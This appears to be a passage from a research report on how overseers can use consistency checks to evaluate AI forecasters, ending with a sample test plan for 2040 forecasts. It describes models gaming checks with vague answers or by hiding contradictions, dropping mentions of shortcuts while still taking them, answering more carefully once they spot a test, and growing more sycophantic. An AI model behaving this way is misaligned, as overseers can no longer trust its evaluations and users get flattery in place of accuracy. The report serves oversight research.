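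A model can also pass the check without resolving a conflict, either by giving a vague answer that contradicts nothing or by keeping the contradiction out of the part of its output that the check covers. Similarly, if training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

Consistency was a useful sign of accuracy among forecasters that nobody had optimized for it, but optimization can reverse that relation. In the experiments with GPT-5.1, the version that received a list of the rules had no violations and a Brier score of 0.158. The model trained without a consistency penalty still had about half of the original sum violations but scored 0.137. An overseer who chose the forecaster with fewer violations would have chosen the less accurate one.

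Using many rules should make these shortcuts harder. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to satisfy many different checks without a consistent model of the world. They suggest randomly sampling different checks for each question. But a consistent model of the world can still be wrong, as in the runs that collapsed into confident falsehoods. A later section discusses keeping some checks out of training.

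### The case for training on consistency

Some failures are only visible when someone compares answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when two users with different opinions ask the same question. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly penalize the difference. They propose maximizing

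L(θ) + λ × E[φ]

where L is the ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, φ scores how well a group of answers fit together, E is the average over groups, and λ sets the weight of consistency. They argue that it is often easier to state how two answers should be related than to write the correct answer to each question.

Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective because a model trained only on φ might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models built to study sycophancy more sycophantic. A model that already flatters users in most of its answers can become more consistent by flattering them in every answer.

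Consistent answers are useful even when they are no more accurate on average. Someone deciding whether to insure against an event can't act sensibly on a 40% chance that it will happen and a 40% chance that it won't. When forecasts are inconsistent, the quality of the advice can also depend on whether the person asks if the event will happen or if it won't.

GPT-5.1 had this problem in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. If a model's forecast for an event is p and its forecast for the opposite is 1 − p, both have the same Brier score whatever happens. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites. After the trained model revised the forecasts, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141. Forecasts for the opposite questions improved more, by 20%, although training on outcomes may account for part of the improvement.

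## Making the checks harder to pass with wrong answers

A model can learn to pass a fixed list of checks without becoming more accurate. But the overseer still controls which questions the model gets and what information it is given to answer them.

### Searching for violations

Random questions rarely expose the worst failures of a strong model, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them in chess. Their genetic algorithm produced pawnless positions, kept the ones whose rating changed most when the board was turned or reflected, and varied those to get new candidates. The engine, Leela, searched 1,600 nodes, or possible future positions, before giving each rating. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount:

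| Change in rating | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

In the first run, changes above 0.75 were nine times as common as among random positions. Small changes were less common, so the search helps only an overseer who cares mainly about severe errors.

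An overseer who can see inside a model can better target the search for inconsistencies. With the model that predicts human-rights violations, paraphrasing a random fact had flipped only borderline predictions. When the researchers instead paraphrased the fact with the most weight in the model's final attention layer, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did.

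Even without such access, adding irrelevant details to a question can expose inconsistencies. *Dutch Books for Language Models* asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Some prompts included a note from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. One of the two most damaging notes was a guess of 70% that the user admitted was uninformed.

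The failure rate from a search doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions, so the overseer still needs a random sample. Searching also magnifies any flaw in the checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 paraphrases accidentally change the meaning of a question. A search for the largest disagreements will tend to return those 20, even if the model is perfectly consistent. Someone therefore has to read whatever the search finds when the questions are in ordinary language.

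### Keeping some checks back

Held-out checks show whether a model has become more consistent in general or only on the rules its developers used. Developers must keep these checks out of tuning as well as training, because choosing the best-scoring of several versions also optimizes for the score.

Suppose training cuts the failure rate from 40% to 2% on the rules it used, but only from 40% to 35% on the held-out rules. Then the model has mostly learned the training rules. Comparing each rule with its own failure rate before training matters because some rules are harder than others.

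An overseer who checks only one held-out rule can misjudge a model. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster without rewarding consistency, and it got better on the And rule but worse on the Negation rule.

Drawing rules at random for each question makes the test harder to prepare for. Suppose a model has learned eight of ten rules perfectly and breaks the other two half the time. One randomly chosen check per question has a 10% chance of finding a violation, so the chance of finding none in 30 questions is about 4%. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using an adversary that writes the checks it expects the forecaster to fail.

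The overseer can also write new checks after seeing an answer. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) does this with a model's explanations. It breaks the question and explanation into short subject-relation-object statements, then uses them to write yes-or-no questions and work out which answers would be consistent with the explanation. For example, if a forecaster expects solar power to grow because batteries will become cheaper, a new question could ask whether battery prices will fall. Developers can't train on the exact question in advance, because it depends on the explanation. But the links between an explanation and the new questions are looser than the laws of probability, so someone has to check whether an unexpected answer really contradicts the explanation.

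If the model has learned the whole family of rules, holding some of them back no longer helps. A model that generalized perfectly from Andrews's proposed training penalty would pass any new probability check, however wrong its forecasts were. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are coherent, so the overseer needs facts about the stock market to show that they are wrong.

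### Questioning separate copies

Police question suspects separately so that neither can adjust their story to fit the other's. Computer scientists have a mathematical version of this, called a multi-prover interactive proof. Several provers try to convince a verifier that a claim is true. They may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start.

Suppose two copies of a model claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The overseer asks one copy for the colour of a country, and the other for the colour of either the same country or a neighbour. A single model that saw both questions could always make the answers fit, but separate copies, each seeing only its own question, have to follow a colouring they agreed on in advance. If they follow different colourings, asking both about the same country catches them.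 If the claim is false, every colouring gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour, and enough random questions will expose it.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gets the same effect with one model. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first, because it has no memory of the first. The method fails if the model can store information anywhere outside the saved state.

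The researchers tested the method on a vote among up to 67 million classifications of partly hidden handwritten digits. The overseer had to check only about 80 of them to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. This guarantee holds only if changing a small share of the classifications would not change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) had already shown how a single untrusted model can prove results of this kind, and rewinding reduces the work required. But the experiment is only a demonstration, because an overseer could estimate a simple majority without any proof by sampling about as many votes.

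Asking questions separately also matters for ordinary forecasts. When GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock in separate sessions, a trader could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked. When it answered all 14 in one prompt, the profit fell almost to what rounding would cause.

However, these proofs depend on two things that forecasts of distant events lack. First, a false claim about the map can't be supported by a consistent set of answers, but a false forecast often can. Second, the overseer in the digit experiment could check individual classifications, but nobody can look up what happens in 2040. Copies of a model with the same weights have learned the same mistakes, so they can give the same false account without communicating.

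*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between answers to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On three of its four datasets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. For two different models, the correlation was about 0.6, so comparing a model's answers with those of a different model, instead of a copy of itself, helps, but the two still share many errors.

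Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second model helps. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models:

| Correlation of errors | Each accepts 20% of false claims | Each accepts 10% of false claims |
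|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both accept 4.0% | Both accept 1.0% |
| 0.26 | Both accept 8.2% | Both accept 3.3% |
| 0.36 | Both accept 9.8% | Both accept 4.2% |
| 0.9 | Both accept 18.4% | Both accept 9.1% |

The middle correlations come from the study, which used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the activations of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, but only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%).

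The overseer should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about who built it. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

Some shared errors can still be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 40 is less than 50 and also that 40 is more than 50, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues also tested the models' written answers on three datasets. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, they found that 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, depending on the dataset. Contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false.

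Models can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is a weaker reason to trust an answer than their disagreement is to investigate it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

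### Combining constraints that rest on different facts

The same formula shows why similar checks add little. Suppose each of two checks misses half of all wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 25% of wrong answers pass both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, 45% pass both, compared with 50% for one check alone. The misses of two negation checks with different wording are likely to be this correlated, because a model can pass both by subtracting its first answer from 100%.

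Kee and colleagues advise combining their shadow test with other ways of estimating where the light comes from, such as the shading on an object. Redrawing a shadow to match the light leaves the object's shading unchanged, so a forger must also relight the object to pass both tests. This is harder, but still possible with good graphics software.

Forecasts based on a false but coherent view of the world satisfy all the probability rules, because those rules rest on logic. Facts from outside the model can catch different errors. For example, the world can't have more 20-year-olds in 2040 than it had six-year-olds in 2026. A forecaster who overestimates births in the early 2020s might give coherent probabilities and still exceed this limit.

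Within one family of rules, testing all the forecasts together is better than testing a few at a time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* does this with a linear program, which looks for a single probability distribution that fits every answer. In one case, a model put the chance that a stock's scaled return would fall between −1 and 0 at 40.00%, between 0 and 1 at 38.33%, and between −1 and 1 at 81.67%. No two of these forecasts conflict, but the three together do, because the first two add up to only 78.33%.

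Questions that link events also expose more inconsistency. When the researchers added 16 questions about the joint returns of two stocks, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the total profit in the single-stock test.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, and these errors are independent, about 18% of correct answers will fail at least one check. An overseer who adds checks therefore needs each one to raise fewer false alarms, or needs more people to review the failures.

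### Choosing known cases

Testing a model on cases with known answers can catch it being consistently wrong, but only if those cases are representative of the situations where it might be wrong. Such cases are hard to find for long-range forecasts. Forecasts of events that were decided last month are easy to score, but predicting an event a few weeks ahead is a different task from predicting what will happen in 2040.

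Consistency can also change with the time horizon. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 for the next trading day, 0.0080 for a day two years ahead and 0.0070 for one five years ahead. The prompts were also worded differently, so the time horizon may not be the only cause. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a pass rate measured on next month's events will hold for events in 2040.

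Older events allow a longer horizon, but the model has probably read how they turned out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested instructions to use only what people knew at the time and found that they could not reproduce real ignorance, so it recommends against using events from before a model's training cutoff.

A model that has memorized the answers to some of the known cases looks more accurate than it is. If it is wrong on 20% of unfamiliar questions but has memorized the answers to 27% of the known cases, its measured error rate will be only 14.6%.

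Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found signs of this in three models' answers to 568 Metaculus questions. On 27% of the questions, all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Removing those questions worsened GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.242. Memory may not explain the whole change, because some of the removed questions were simply easy. The score of Metaculus's human forecasters also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, although they made their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

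Even if a model doesn't remember the answers to known cases, it can also make them a misleading test by identifying them as a test and answering them more carefully than other questions. The overseer can make this less likely by mixing known cases with unresolved questions in the same format and using each known case only once.

An overseer could get long-range cases from a model whose training data doesn't cover the events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and tests it and similar models for knowledge of events after their cutoff dates. An overseer could ask such a model about 1927, which is as far from 1913 as 2040 is from 2026. The answers would show whether, for that model, passing a consistency check is evidence of accuracy 14 years ahead. The result might not carry over to a modern forecaster, which has different training and abilities.

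### A plan for forecasts of 2040

Suppose a planning ministry wants to use an AI forecaster for 200 yes-or-no questions about 2040, such as whether solar power will supply more than half of the country's electricity. The ministry could test the forecaster as follows, though the numbers in the test are only a reasonable starting point.

The developers may use the probability rules Negation, Paraphrase and Consequence for training and tuning. The ministry holds out the rules Cond, CondCond and But, along with all external facts, such as the limit on 20-year-olds. A forecaster who always answers 50% fails those three rules. Cond also tracked accuracy best among forecasters that nobody had optimized for it, and holding it out helps to preserve that link with accuracy.

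Once the developers stop changing the model, the ministry's staff write five held-out checks for each question, choosing the rules at random from those that apply. Each check needs about two extra questions, which makes 2,200 questions in total. The forecaster answers each one five times in separate sessions, without shared memory and with the same set of news articles. That comes to 11,000 answers, compared with the 365,100 that *Dutch Books for Language Models* collected. The staff also search for violations on 50 of the questions and report those results separately.

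The ministry averages the five answers to each question and counts a probability check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. An external check fails if a forecast contradicts the fact. To measure noise, the staff repeat some questions in the same words and compare the two averages. If noise alone often exceeds the threshold, they collect more answers instead of raising the threshold. The forecaster passes if it fails at most 5% of the 1,000 held-out checks. This limit is strict, given that o1-mini failed 41% to 66% of its Cond checks.

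To get cases with known answers, the staff add 300 questions on the same subjects that will resolve between 2027 and 2030, and write held-out checks for these too. They store the forecasts and calculate Brier scores as the questions resolve. If forecasts that passed their checks turn out no more accurate than those that failed, a pass shows only that the forecasts are consistent with one another. The staff can also see whether any difference in accuracy shrinks as the forecast horizon grows from one year to four. Until the questions start to resolve, the only cases with known answers are events decided since the model's training cutoff.

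When a check fails, someone first confirms that the questions are linked as intended. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that battery prices will halve, a 30% chance that, if they do, solar will supply more than half of electricity, and a 10% chance of both. The first two forecasts imply an 18% chance of both, which contradicts the third. The staff pass all three forecasts, with the forecaster's reasons, to a separate model trained to reconcile conflicting forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, such a model improved accuracy more than adjusting the numbers alone did. The staff then test the revised forecasts with new checks, because they have already given the old ones to the separate model.

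If the conflict remains, the ministry reports a range of 10% to 18% and relies on the forecast only for decisions that would be the same at either end. The original failure still counts towards the 5% limit, so the ministry can't pass by repairing forecasts that failed.

If the forecaster fails 30 of the 1,000 checks, the ministry can report a 3% failure rate on held-out checks written after the forecaster's training ended. It should also name the rules and give the Brier scores available so far. It cannot report that the forecasts for 2040 are 97% accurate, or even that they are probably accurate, because a forecaster with a coherent but mistaken view of solar costs could get the same result.
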